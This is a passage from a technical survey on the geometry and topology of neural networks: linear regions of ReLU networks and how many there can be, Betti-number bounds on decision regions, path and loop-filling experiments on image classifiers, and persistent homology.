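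Finding T and t for one input takes little more than running the network on it and recording which units are on. This gives an exact linear formula for the network's output near that input, even if the network is large. Whether these formulas together usefully describe the whole network depends on how many regions there are.

### The spline view

The same structure has a description that covers more activation functions. A spline is a function made by joining simple pieces. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), whose work Gaines and Bi review, analysed ReLU networks as max-affine spline operators. A max-affine spline takes the largest of several affine functions at each point:

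s(x) = max(a1 · x + c1, ..., ak · x + ck).

A ReLU unit is a spline that takes the larger of two affine functions, one of which is always 0. Leaky ReLU takes the larger of z and εz for a small positive ε, and max pooling, common in image networks, takes the largest of several units' outputs. A layer is a list of such splines, and the record of which affine function is largest in each one replaces the activation pattern.

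Gaines and Bi mention that this work also identified the boundaries of the regions with the roots of a polynomial. For one ReLU layer, this polynomial can be the product of all the units' affine functions w_i · x + b_i, which is zero exactly where at least one unit switches on or off. Gaines and Bi add that the spline view does not directly show how the regions fit together.

### Counting the regions of one layer

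Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks*, reduced counting the regions of one layer to an old geometry problem, which is to find how many pieces n hyperplanes can cut space into. In the plane, the answer comes from adding one line at a time. If no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point, the nth line crosses the earlier lines at n - 1 points, which divide it into n stretches. Each stretch cuts one existing region in two, so the nth line adds n regions. A layer of 8 units on two inputs therefore has at most 1 + (1 + 2 + ... + 8) = 37 regions, and a layer of 4 units has at most 11.

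In higher dimensions, the earlier hyperplanes cut each new one into regions with one dimension fewer, and each of these adds one region to the total. Zaslavsky (1975) gave the general result. One layer of n1 units on n0 inputs has at most

C(n1, 0) + C(n1, 1) + ... + C(n1, n0)

regions, where C(n1, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n1. Hyperplanes in general position, meaning without parallels or coincidental meetings, always reach this maximum. If the layer has no more units than inputs, the sum equals 2^n1 and every activation pattern occurs. With many more units than inputs, it grows roughly like n1^n0 / n0!.

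### How depth can multiply regions

A second layer can do better by reusing its cuts. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the first layer has four units, two for each input. From two units one can build the function

t(x) = ReLU(2x) - ReLU(4x - 2),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. It folds the interval in half and stretches it to its original length. Applied to both inputs, it folds the unit square into quarters and maps each quarter onto the whole square. The second layer can absorb the subtraction into its own weights.

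Each of the four units in the second layer then adds a line across the folded square, and the four lines divide it into at most 11 regions. Unfolding the square copies these regions into each quarter, just as a cut through a sheet of paper folded in four appears in every quarter. The 8 units therefore produce at most 4 × 11 = 44 regions, while 8 units in a single layer produce at most 37.

Montúfar and colleagues generalised this construction. For n0 inputs and L hidden layers of widths n1 to nL, none narrower than n0, the maximum number of regions is at least

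floor(n1/n0)^n0 × ... × floor(n_(L-1)/n0)^n0 × [C(nL, 0) + ... + C(nL, n0)],

where floor rounds down to a whole number. Each layer except the last multiplies the count by its number of folded copies. If every layer has width n, the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers. For a single layer with the same total number of units, the maximum grows only like (Ln)^n0. This gave researchers a possible reason for the success of deep networks. Montúfar and colleagues also compared one layer of 20 units with two layers of 10 on a two-dimensional classification task, and the deeper network followed the desired boundary more closely.

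For an upper limit, the simplest argument counts patterns. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N, which is 256 for 8 units. A better bound comes from applying the one-layer formula repeatedly. Inside any existing region, the next layer's boundaries are flat, so it can cut that region into no more pieces than the formula allows. Huchette and colleagues credit Montúfar (2017) with the bound

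product over layers l of [C(n_l, 0) + ... + C(n_l, d_l)],

where d_l is the smallest of n0 and the widths of the layers before l. Two layers of 4 units on two inputs can therefore have at most 11 × 11 = 121 regions.

The true maximum is lower than 121 because only one first-layer unit is on in at least some of the 11 first-layer regions. In those regions, the layer's output varies along a line, which the four second-layer units can cut into at most five pieces instead of 11. Serra and colleagues (2018) identified this loss and used it to tighten the bound. Huchette and colleagues call it the bottleneck effect and cite later work reporting that residual connections prevent it, so ResNets tend to have more regions.

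### How many regions networks have

These results apply to weights chosen to produce as many regions as possible. At the other extreme, a network whose weights and biases are all zero has a single region. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, asked where networks with ordinary weights fall between the two.

Telgarsky (2015) constructed a sawtooth network that makes 2^n teeth from only 3n + 4 units. In a later experiment, adding random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the network's weights and biases destroyed most of the teeth. Montúfar and colleagues had argued that large region counts do not depend on one exact setting of the weights, because every region has some volume and survives a small enough change. Random weights therefore have a positive probability of producing many regions, but Montúfar and colleagues noted that this probability may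 be very small, so their argument is compatible with the experiment.

Hanin and Rolnick then proved that, at random initialisation, the average number of regions along a line segment through the input space is proportional to the segment's length times the number of units, regardless of how the units are arranged into layers. They explain that the weighted sum a unit receives rarely rises and falls many times along the segment, so it usually crosses the unit's threshold only a few times. Each unit therefore adds a roughly constant number of boundaries, whereas the folding construction would multiply the existing boundaries.

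To check this during training, Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST to between 95% and 98% test accuracy. In each of six runs, they counted the regions along 100 lines, each through the origin and a training image. At initialisation, the count was close to the number of units. It fell slightly early in training and then rose again, but stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value over 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Their theorem also covers trained weights if the distribution of those weights meets certain conditions. They do not prove that it does, so the evidence for trained networks is experimental.

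*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, a second 2019 paper by Hanin and Rolnick, bounds the average number of regions in the whole input space rather than along a line. As Huchette and colleagues summarise it, the average for a network with N units and n0 inputs is at most of the order of (TN)^n0 / n0! when N exceeds n0, where T is a constant that depends on the distribution of the weights. This is the same growth as for a network with one layer. Hanin and Rolnick's experiments suggested that shallow networks have slightly more regions than deep ones, and they argued that ordinary training is unlikely to change these results much.

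For a network with ten inputs and ten layers of 100 units, the folding construction gives about 10^103 regions, whereas the bound on the average, N^n0 / n0!, is about 3 × 10^23 before including the constant T. The average is therefore far below the maximum but still enormous. When a network has fewer units than inputs, the bound on the average is on the order of 2^N, no better than counting all activation patterns. "Surprisingly few" refers to the effect of depth, and a network that takes thousands of pixels as input can still have far too many regions to list.

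Gaines and Bi enumerated every region of some very small networks trained on data from three round clusters, and averaged the results over five runs for each architecture. For networks with two inputs, their counts compare with the theoretical bounds as follows.

| Hidden layers | Total units | Largest possible count is at least | Largest possible count is at most | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
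| 8 | 8 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| 4, 4 | 8 | 44 | 121 | 30.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 137 | 137 | 137 |
| 8, 8 | 16 | 592 | 1,369 | 135.2 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 704 | 14,641 | 87.8 |

A single layer has the same count before and after training, because its hyperplanes are almost always in general position. The deeper networks could have had more regions than single layers with the same number of units, but on average they had fewer. With five inputs and 16 units, one layer had about 6,885 regions, two layers 5,803 and four layers 1,207. These tasks are so easy that they may not require many regions, but the results are consistent with Hanin and Rolnick's account. The fact that depth can multiply regions is therefore weak evidence that it does so in trained networks. A lower count also doesn't show that depth is useless, because it doesn't measure where the regions lie or how their affine maps differ.

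### Shapes and neighbours

The number of regions also doesn't show whether their shapes are simple or complicated. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023) measured a region's complexity by its number of faces, the flat sides that separate it from its neighbours. A region can have at most one face per unit. They informally called a region, or polytope, simple if it has fewer than half that many faces, and reported that ReLU networks mostly have simple polytopes both at initialisation and after training. They proposed that this happens because regions are already small by the time later layers cut them, so later boundaries rarely meet inside the same region. A cut that meets no other cut inside a region leaves two pieces that are seldom more complicated than the original.

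Gaines and Bi proved more generally that in a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs, the average number of neighbours per region is at most 2d, whatever the width or depth, except for weights that occur with probability zero. A cell in a d-dimensional grid has 2d neighbours (4 for a square, 6 for a cube), so an average region has no more faces than a grid cell. If the first layer has at least d units, every region also has at least d neighbours.

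The proof adds the units one at a time, earlier layers first. In two dimensions, suppose a new bent line has k straight segments. It cuts k regions in two, which adds k regions. It also adds k new edges and splits at most k existing edges where it crosses them. Each new region therefore adds at most two edges, or at most d faces in d dimensions. The total number of faces never exceeds d times the number of regions, and since two regions share each face, the average region has at most 2d neighbours.

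This seems to conflict with a construction by Fan and colleagues, in which the average number of faces approaches the number of first-layer units and so can exceed 2d. Its first-layer hyperplanes all pass through one point, and some second-layer weights grow without limit so that the second layer cuts only one complicated region. The theorem by Gaines and Bi does not cover such special arrangements. After a slight random change to the weights, the average would be at most 2d.

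The bound is more informative for networks with few inputs. In networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 units, Gaines and Bi measured an average of 9.8 neighbours, close to the limit of 10 and far below the 64 faces that a region could have. With 784 inputs the limit is 1,568, but a network with three layers of 64 units has only 192 units, so no region could come near that number.

They also studied how many boundaries a path must cross to get from one region to another. They treat the regions as points in a graph, with edges joining neighbouring regions. The diameter of this graph is the number of crossings on the shortest route between the two regions that are furthest apart. For a single layer of m units, the diameter is at most m, because a straight path crosses each hyperplane at most once. With a second layer, a straight path visits at most m + 1 first-layer regions and crosses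 each second-layer boundary at most once within each region. Repeating this argument for ℓ layers of width m gives at most (m + 1)^ℓ crossings, a bound that does not depend on the number of inputs.

The estimated diameters were much smaller than the bound. For four layers of 16 units, the bound is 83,521, but the estimated diameter averaged 81 with two inputs and 71 with five. The average number of regions rose from about 2,100 with two inputs to about 5 million with five, so adding inputs created many more regions without increasing the estimated diameter.

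Gaines and Bi also examined networks trained on real data. For images, they could analyse only the final layers, which were three layers of 8 units acting on a 5-dimensional representation for MNIST and two layers of 64 units acting on a 10-dimensional representation for CIFAR-10. They analysed all of a 128-unit network that predicts Californian house prices from 8 inputs. They found every region for MNIST, but stopped the search after 8 million regions for CIFAR-10 and the house-price network.

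In all three networks, regions containing training data tended to have more than 2d neighbours, although the average over all regions was below 2d. The data therefore occupy unusually complicated regions, which Gaines and Bi say they cannot yet fully explain. This limits what the average reveals about a network, since most regions contain no data.

### Exact slices and local density

To study larger networks, researchers compute the partition exactly on a small part of the input space. Hanin and Rolnick, as described by Huchette and colleagues, started with a line segment or a rectangle and cut it wherever the boundary of a first-layer unit crossed it. The first layer is affine on each piece, so the second-layer boundaries are straight there and cut the piece further. Repeating this for all layers gives every region that intersects the original segment or rectangle. Hanin and Rolnick drew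 the regions of an MNIST network with three layers of 64 units on a flat two-dimensional slice through its 784-dimensional input space.

SplineCam (Humayun and colleagues, 2023) draws exact two-dimensional slices of this kind, including the decision boundary. Each slice describes only the inputs on its plane. It omits regions that the plane doesn't cross, and a region that looks like a triangle in the slice may have hundreds of faces in other directions. Most inputs on an arbitrary plane through pixel space are also not recognisable images.

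Another approach is to measure how densely the boundaries lie near particular inputs. For a ReLU network, the distance from an input to the nearest boundary is

min over units z of |z(x) - b_z| / |∇z(x)|,

where z(x) is the unit's weighted input, b_z its threshold and ∇z(x) the gradient, which measures how fast z changes as x moves. Hanin and Rolnick computed this distance for 10,000 random points throughout training. The average stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of units. It grew early in training and then shrank. They suggested that networks may first learn general patterns, which enlarges the regions, and later fit individual examples, which makes them smaller. They called this explanation speculation.

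Later studies leave it unclear how regions near the data change. According to Huchette and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues (2020) saw boundaries move away from the training data, whereas He and colleagues (2021) conjectured that regions near training examples become smaller. Zhang and Wu (2020) found that networks trained with different methods can have regions of very different shapes even when their accuracy is similar. In their experiments, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, produced more regions around the decision boundary.

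Humayun and colleagues (2024) used local density to study delayed generalisation, in which a network starts to do well on new inputs long after its training error has fallen almost to zero. Fan and colleagues describe this measure as the density of linear regions. A local measure suits this question better than the total count because boundaries could move without changing the total. Craighero and colleagues (2020), also cited by Huchette and colleagues, found that networks often classify inputs in large regions correctly and inputs in small regions incorrectly. Region size may help to flag doubtful answers, but it does not show which features of the input led to the mistake.

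### Smooth activations and attention

All these results require piecewise linear activation functions. Gaines and Bi say that their results could extend to other piecewise linear functions but have no immediate implications for other activations. They also cannot yet describe how convolutional layers or skip connections affect the geometry. Neither GELU nor softmax attention is piecewise linear, so transformers that use either have no exact linear regions.

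GELU is the milder case. ReLU multiplies z by a gate that is either 0 or 1, while GELU multiplies it by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal random number is less than z:

GELU(z) = z Φ(z).

GELU's gate is 0.02 at z = -2, 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.98 at z = 2. In spline terms, ReLU picks the larger of 0 and z, while GELU takes a weighted average of the two. For a single unit, the outputs differ by at most about 0.17, but the differences can build up over many layers.

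The formula f(x) = T x + t still holds for a network with GELU units if D1 and D2 contain the soft gates in place of zeros and ones. But the gates change whenever x changes, so T and t apply to a single input instead of a whole region. With ReLU, T is also the derivative of the network and so predicts the effect of a small change to the input, but with GELU the derivative is a different matrix. For one unit at z = 1, the gate is 0.84 while the slope of GELU is 1.08.

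Part of this description still applies to networks with smooth activations. Each unit still has a set of inputs where z = 0, which is flat for the first layer and curved for later ones, and the signs of z still give every input a pattern. The network is almost affine where every unit is far from zero, but in a large network this is rarely true of all units at once. Hanin and Rolnick measured a distance of about 1/N to the nearest boundary in ReLU networks with N units, so almost any input is close to a point where some unit switches. Each of these units may have little effect on the output, but the areas where they switch gradually overlap, so dividing the input space into regions with sharp boundaries becomes a poor approximation.

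Attention departs further from linear regions. For each token, an attention head computes a score s_j for every token j it can read from, and then averages their vectors v_j:

output = a_1 v_1 + ... + a_n v_n, with a_j = exp(s_j) / [exp(s_1) + ... + exp(s_n)].

Every weight a_j is positive, so no token is completely off. If there are only two tokens and their scores differ by 5, the higher-scoring one gets a weight of about 0.993, which is close to a definite choice. If the weights were fixed, the output would be a linear function of the vectors v_j, but in the actual network the weights also change with the input.

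Replacing softmax with a strict choice of the highest score would give the network definite regions, but they would still not be polytopes. Each score is the product of two quantities that both depend on the input, one from the token that reads and one from the token it reads from, so the inputs where two scores are equal generally form a curved, quadratic surface. The counting arguments for hyperplanes would therefore not apply.

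Huchette and colleagues explain that a softmax at the output of an otherwise piecewise linear classifier turns the outputs into probabilities without changing which one is largest. The probabilities are no longer piecewise linear functions of the input, but each decision region is still a union of polyhedra.

To count regions in a network with a smooth activation function, one can also replace the function with an approximation made of straight pieces. Fan and colleagues cite work that did this and tracked the count during training to detect overfitting, where a network fits its training examples too closely. The count depends partly on the approximation, since using more pieces for each unit creates more boundaries without changing the original network.

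## The shape of decision regions

Within a linear region, a ReLU classifier's scores are all affine, so the inputs for which a given class scores highest form a polyhedron. Huchette and colleagues describe the decision region of that class as the union of these polyhedra over all linear regions.

In the three-unit network that separates the disc from the ring, the units switch on or off along three lines, which divide the plane into a triangle and six unbounded regions. The network assigns class A where the sum of the three units' outputs is below a small positive threshold. This covers the whole triangle and a small part of each of the other six regions, so A's decision region is a hexagon made of seven polygons, with b0 = 1 and b1 = 0. Class B gets the rest of the plane, which surrounds the hexagon and has b0 = 1 and b1 = 1. The number of linear regions does not determine b0 or b1, since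 a negative threshold would keep all seven linear regions but leave A's decision region empty.

In *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology*, Guss and Salakhutdinov (2018) explain why pieces and holes measure what a classifier can express. If no network of a given architecture can produce a decision region with the same Betti numbers as the class it should cover, then every network of that architecture misclassifies some points, however it was trained. The theorem assumes that the two classes together fill the space. If there are gaps between them, a region with the wrong topology can still classify all the data correctly. For example, a filled disc can cover a ring-shaped class without error if no points of the other class lie in the hole. The misclassified set can also be very small, as with the narrow networks that almost separate the disc from the ring.

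### How many pieces and holes are possible

Bianchini and Scarselli (2014), in *On the Complexity of Neural Network Classifiers*, were the first to use Betti numbers in this way. For a network with n inputs, h hidden units and a single output f, they took the set S of inputs with f(x) ≥ 0 and added up its Betti numbers:

B(S) = b0(S) + b1(S) + ... + b_(n-1)(S).

They proved that with one hidden layer of arctangent units, which have an S-shaped response like tanh, B(S) is at most of the order of (n + h)^(n+2). For a fixed number of inputs, this grows only polynomially with the number of units. If the activation function is a polynomial of degree r, one hidden layer gives

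B(S) ≤ (1/2)(2 + r)(1 + r)^(n-1),

which does not depend on h at all. A weighted sum of polynomials of degree r still has degree at most r, so extra units cannot make the boundary more complicated than that degree allows. With two inputs and r = 2, the limit is 6.

In deep networks, B(S) can grow exponentially with the number of units, even when each layer has only two units. The known upper bound is far higher. For a deep network of ten arctangent units, one of its factors alone is 2^190, or about 10^57. Bianchini and Scarselli could not prove polynomial growth for a single layer of tanh units, and they connect this gap to unsolved problems in algebraic topology.

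A sum of Betti numbers also mixes pieces with holes. Ergen and Grillo (2024), in *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, bound each Betti number separately, for the set where the output of a ReLU network is at most zero. Let the network have d inputs and L hidden layers of widths n1 to nL, with nL at least 4d, and let

M = 2 floor(n1/(2d)) × ... × 2 floor(n_(L-1)/(2d)).

For suitable weights, b0 is at least of the order of M^d × nL, and b_k is at least of the order of M^k × nL for k between 1 and d - 1. With two inputs, each additional layer of 8 units multiplies M by 4 and the bound on b0 by 16.

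The construction uses the same folding that Montúfar and colleagues used to multiply linear regions. All hidden layers except the last fold the unit cube into M^d small copies, and the last one cuts nested shells around one corner of the folded cube. In two dimensions, each shell is a quarter of a ring. Across the square, unfolding joins the quarters from four neighbouring copies into a closed ring around their shared corner.

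Ergen and Grillo show upper bounds: b0 and b_(d-1) are at most of the order of (n1 × ... × nL)^d, and the other Betti numbers have the same bound with exponent d² instead of d. If the depth is fixed, all these bounds are polynomial in the width. Depth therefore makes an exponential difference to how complicated a region can be for a given number of units, although two hidden layers can reach any required Betti numbers if they are wide enough.

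In *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness of ReLU*, Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) proved that, for almost all weights, a ReLU network with n inputs and one hidden layer of n + 1 units has at most one bounded piece in a decision region. With two inputs, three hidden units can therefore enclose one disc in the plane but not two separate ones.

Later work studies the data manifold or the network's outputs instead of the decision region. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of Neural Network Expressive Power via Manifold Topology*, use the topology and geometry of a data manifold to bound the size of ReLU network that suffices for it. Beshkov (2026), in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, counts holes in the set of outputs, which also works for networks that predict numbers instead of labels.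 By his formula, a network with two inputs, ten hidden units and four outputs is enough to produce a shape with the Betti numbers of a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

### When every class must be connected

The number of pieces also depends on width. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every decision region of a network is connected if three conditions hold:

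- No hidden layer is wider than the layer before it, so none is wider than the input.
- Each activation function is continuous, always increases, and takes every real value. Leaky ReLU does this, but ReLU and tanh do not.
- Every hidden layer's weight matrix has full rank, which means that it flattens space no more than its width requires.

The proof works backwards from the output. In the last hidden layer's space, the points that belong to a class satisfy linear inequalities, so they form a convex set. Undoing the activation function keeps this set connected because the inverse is continuous. Undoing the affine map moves the set to the previous layer and, if that layer is wider, extends it along the directions that the map had flattened. This also keeps the set connected, and repeating both steps leads back to the input. With a single hidden layer, the activation function doesn't have to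 take every real value, so the theorem also covers tanh.

If a layer is wider than the one before, the argument fails, because the earlier layer's outputs reach only a thin slice of the wider space. A connected set in that space can intersect the slice in several separate pieces. This happens in the interval example, where two units act on one input and class B gets two pieces.

Nguyen and colleagues also show that the theorem is false for ordinary ReLU, using a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. Where x1 ≤ 0, the first unit is off and the network's output depends only on x2. The network assigns class 1 there when x2 is below 1, class 2 when it is between 1 and 4, and class 1 again when it is above 4. The two parts of class 1 do not connect anywhere else in the plane. ReLU has collapsed the half-plane onto a line, so the two-unit second layer is in effect wider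 than its one-dimensional input.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrated such a forced connection with a data set made by rotating one handwritten 1. The red class contained rotations of up to 5 degrees in either direction, and the blue class contained rotations of 15 to 20 degrees in either direction. They trained a leaky ReLU network with one hidden layer of 784 units, equal to the number of pixels, and it classified all the training images correctly. The theorem implies that the network's blue region is connected, even though the blue images form two separate groups. They found a path between the groups, made of two straight segments that meet at a slightly altered red image the network labelled blue. The network classified 10,000 evenly spaced points on each segment as blue with high confidence, although many of these images looked like the red class.

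They conclude that at least one layer should be wider than the input, because a network that cannot separate the parts of a class has to connect them, and an attacker could use the images on the connecting path. The experiment supports this for one artificial data set, but it does not show that wider networks lack such paths.

### What training finds

The connectedness theorem and the upper bounds on Betti numbers apply to every network that meets their conditions, trained or not. The lower bounds only guarantee that some setting of the weights produces a complicated region. Ergen and Grillo prove that their construction survives small changes to the weights, but this does not make it likely to arise in training. The same is true of the folding construction for linear regions.

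Guss and Salakhutdinov measured what training achieves on data with known topology. They sampled 5,000 points at a time from mixtures of discs and rings in the plane, with up to 30 pieces and 30 holes. They trained ReLU networks with one to six layers, varying the number of units in the first layer from 1 to 500 and using 100 random starts for each architecture. For a class made of two discs and two rings, no network with one hidden layer of 12 or fewer units learned the right shape, but a network with 26 units could. For data with two pieces and one hole, three-layer networks failed unless the first layer had at least 4 units. They call such thresholds topological phase transitions.

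Holes were much harder to learn than pieces for networks with one hidden layer. The results for one to four layers led Guss and Salakhutdinov to conjecture that the largest possible b0 grows at least like h^ℓ, where h is the width of the first layer and ℓ the number of layers. The width needed for a class with b0 pieces would then shrink to about the ℓth root of b0. Ergen and Grillo's lower bound proves this conjecture about what networks can represent, but whether training reaches that many pieces remains an experimental question. Guss and Salakhutdinov's experiments used a lenient score, which divided the number of pieces or holes in the network's region by the true number and capped the result at 1, so a network with too many pieces could still get the maximum score.

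They also tried to use the thresholds to choose a network for a new data set. They estimated the data set's Betti numbers by persistent homology, which records the distance scales over which each hole exists, and predicted the minimum network width from a formula fitted to the synthetic data. On four data sets, the error at the predicted width was close to zero, but the prediction depended heavily on which holes they dismissed as noise.

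For photographs, Guss and Salakhutdinov first had to compress CIFAR-10 from 3,072 dimensions to three. A sample of 1,000 car pictures then produced a structure of more than 20 million simplices (points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional relatives), in which they found one large loop and several smaller ones. They suggest that the loops reflect cars seen from different angles. They argue that an accurate enough compression roughly preserves the topology, but they don't show that theirs was accurate enough, and their analysis couldn't detect holes that need more than three dimensions.

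### The topology of the boundary

A class can have a complicated shape while its boundary with the other class is simple, as when it forms a ring with no points of the other class in the hole. *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection* (Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody, 2018) therefore estimates the topology of the boundary directly. The method first connects each point to nearby points of the opposite class. It then connects any two points of the same class that share such a neighbour, and fills in triangles and higher-dimensional simplices between them. Points far from the other class have no such neighbours and drop out, so the resulting shape follows the boundary.

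The result depends on how "nearby" is defined. Ramamurthy and colleagues tested two definitions on a plane with two separate closed boundaries, a small one sampled densely and a large one sampled sparsely. When they used one distance for all points, the hole inside the smaller boundary disappeared almost as soon as it formed. When they scaled the distance to the local density, both boundaries and both holes appeared together over a range of scales. They also prove that a related construction, which takes too much computation to use in practice, recovers the boundary's topology from enough samples. The proof requires that the classes overlap only near the boundary and that the samples are dense relative to how sharply the boundary bends.

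They intend the method for a marketplace where customers choose among trained networks without being able to test them all on their own data. They report that, in experiments with MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, networks generalise well when the topological complexity of their boundary matches that of the data. The method may therefore help customers choose a network, but it does not identify which features of a picture the network uses.

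### Paths between photographs

For large image classifiers, researchers have mostly tested whether a class's decision region is connected by looking for paths that stay inside it. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) start with the straight line between two images that the classifier labels the same. If part of the line leaves the region, they move the line's midpoint to the nearest point they can find with that label, then repeat this on both halves. They check the resulting chain of straight segments at sampled points.

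Fawzi and colleagues applied this search to CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, with 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. The first image in each pair was an ordinary photograph. The second was another photograph with the same label, a photograph from another class altered just enough to receive that label, or random noise altered in the same way. The search found a path for every pair, and the paths were nearly straight. They concluded that deep networks create one large connected region per class. Nguyen and colleagues' theorem cannot explain this result, because CaffeNet uses ordinary ReLU.

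The regions are connected but not convex. About 80% of random mixtures of two images with the same label kept that label, but mixtures of five or more usually did not. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar pattern for correctly classified pictures of ships. The straight line between two pictures stayed within the class for 89% of pairs, and every pair could be joined by a chain of straight lines within the class. The paper infers that the region is star-shaped, but chains between pairs do not show that a single point can be joined to every other by a straight line within the region, as a star shape requires.

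A path is good evidence that its two endpoints are connected, apart from the small risk that the label changes between the checked points. It is weaker evidence that the whole region is connected. If 1,000 independent pairs all succeed, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such pairs would fail. This rules out a second piece containing a substantial share of the sampled images, but the region could still have any number of small pieces that the samples missed. A failed search would not have shown that two images were disconnected, because the method might have missed a path.

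Fawzi and colleagues also measured how the boundary curves in two smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10. At the boundary points closest to 1,000 images, the boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, many of which were shared across images. They then compared these shared directions with adversarial changes, the smallest changes that alter an image's label. The 200 most important shared directions contained 0.64 of the length of an average adversarial change in one network and 0.60 in the other. They contained 0.25 of the length of random noise, about what chance predicts for 200 of 3,072 directions, and only 0.10 or 0.09 of the length of the difference between two images. Straight lines between images therefore mostly avoid the directions in which the network is most sensitive, which helps to explain how a class can be well connected even though tiny changes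 can push any of its images over the boundary.

### What a slice can show

A plane through three images gives a picture of the regions between them. If the images are x1, x2 and x3, every point of the plane has the form

x1 + s(x2 - x1) + t(x3 - x1),

and colouring each pair (s, t) by the network's label produces a map. Somepalli and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, used planes through triples of images to study whether separately trained networks arrive at similar decision regions.

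Such a map shows exactly how the labels vary on its plane, so it is well suited to comparing two networks on the same images. It is less useful for counting pieces and holes. A cross-section of a doughnut can be two separate discs, although the doughnut is one piece. A cross-section of a hollow sphere can be a circle, which has b1 = 1, although the sphere has b1 = 0. Points that are connected within a slice are also connected in the full region, but separate pieces of a slice may well join outside it.

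In one of Fawzi and colleagues' figures, the straight line between two images with the same label passes through four other decision regions, so the class looks disconnected in that two-dimensional slice. But their search found a path between the images that leaves the slice and keeps the same label throughout. A fragmented slice is therefore evidence that the boundary is complicated, but not that the class is disconnected.

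### Filling loops

A connected region can still have holes, which paths between pairs of points would not reveal. Such holes can exist even in high dimensions, because removing a flat set with two dimensions fewer than the space always leaves loops that cannot shrink to a point. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, therefore extended the search from paths to surfaces. They joined four images with the same label into a loop using Fawzi and colleagues' method, then tried to fill the loop with a surface on which every point keeps that label. Their procedure divides the surface into ever smaller four-sided patches and moves any new corner with the wrong label back into the region. It accepts a patch if all its sampled points have the right label, or if its corners have the right label and differ by no more than about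 half a brightness level per pixel.

They tested 1,000 loops in each of six ImageNet classifiers, including two transformers, and filled all 6,000. This is consistent with simply connected regions, which are in one piece and contain only loops that can shrink to a point within the region. They also filled all 2,000 loops in two CIFAR-100 networks, but only 877 of 1,520 in untrained networks whose scores they had adjusted so that more than one class appeared. The other 643 attempts reached the limit on subdivision, so fillings may still exist for those loops.

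To check that the method can detect a hole, they ran it on an artificial region in 3,072 dimensions with a hole of known size. When the hole's radius was at least half a brightness level, the method correctly failed to fill a loop around it. At a quarter of a level or less, it missed the hole and accepted the surface filling the loop. When Swaminathan and Akgün sampled two accepted surfaces more densely, 6 of 8,450 points had the wrong label. The loops came from the first four suitable images of each class, so the test could not find holes far from those images.

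A classifier with a single affine layer also has connected decision regions without holes, because each region is convex. Deep networks can in theory produce regions with exponentially many pieces and holes, but in the tests so far, the regions of ImageNet classifiers have had the same b0 and b1 as those of a linear classifier. On this evidence, these two numbers do not distinguish the two kinds of classifier.

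## Tracking components and holes from layer to layer

Decision regions include many inputs that resemble no real data. To see how a network reaches its labels, one can instead follow the data through the layers and count the pieces and holes of each class on the way. Naitzat and colleagues set out to measure the sequence

b(M) → b(M1) → b(M2) → ... → b(ML),

where M is the shape of a class in the input space, Mj is its shape after layer j, and b lists the Betti numbers. In practice, researchers have only a finite number of points from each shape, and a finite set of points has no holes. Persistent homology gets around this by treating nearby points as connected.

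### From points to holes

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a distance e and join every two points that are at most e apart.
2. Fill in a triangle wherever three points are all joined to each other, a tetrahedron wherever four are, and so on in higher dimensions.
3. Count the pieces, loops and voids of the resulting shape.
4. Increase e from zero and record the values at which each piece or hole appears and disappears.

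The four corners of a square with sides of length 1 show how this works.

| Distance e | Edges | Triangles | Tetrahedra | b0 | b1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| From 1 to 1.414 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.414 and above | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At e = 1 the four sides appear, joining the four pieces into one and forming a loop. At e = 1.414, the length of a diagonal, every corner connects to every other. The triangles then fill the loop, and the tetrahedron fills the void between the triangles.

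For larger sets of points, the counting is a matter of linear algebra. Let the matrix ∂k have one column for each k-dimensional simplex (edges for k = 1, triangles for k = 2), with a 1 for each of its faces and a 0 elsewhere. With arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0,

b_k = (number of k-dimensional simplices) - rank(∂k) - rank(∂(k+1)).

The first two terms together count the independent closed loops or surfaces, and the last subtracts those that higher-dimensional simplices fill. For the square at e = 1, b1 = 4 - 3 - 0 = 1. At e = 1.414, b1 = 6 - 3 - 3 = 0.

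Each piece or hole has a bar that runs from the distance at which it appears to the distance at which it disappears. The square's loop has a short bar, from 1 to 1.414. For 100 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the loop lasts from about 0.06 to 1.75. Researchers usually treat long bars as features of the underlying shape and short ones as noise. They still have to decide how long a bar must be to count as a feature, and if they want a single set of Betti numbers, they have to choose one value of e.

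### Shapes with known holes

Naitzat and colleagues avoided part of this problem by making data sets whose Betti numbers they knew in advance.

| Data set | Class A | Class B | Betti numbers of A | Betti numbers of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-I | Nine discs | The larger disc around them, with nine holes | (9, 0) | (1, 9) |
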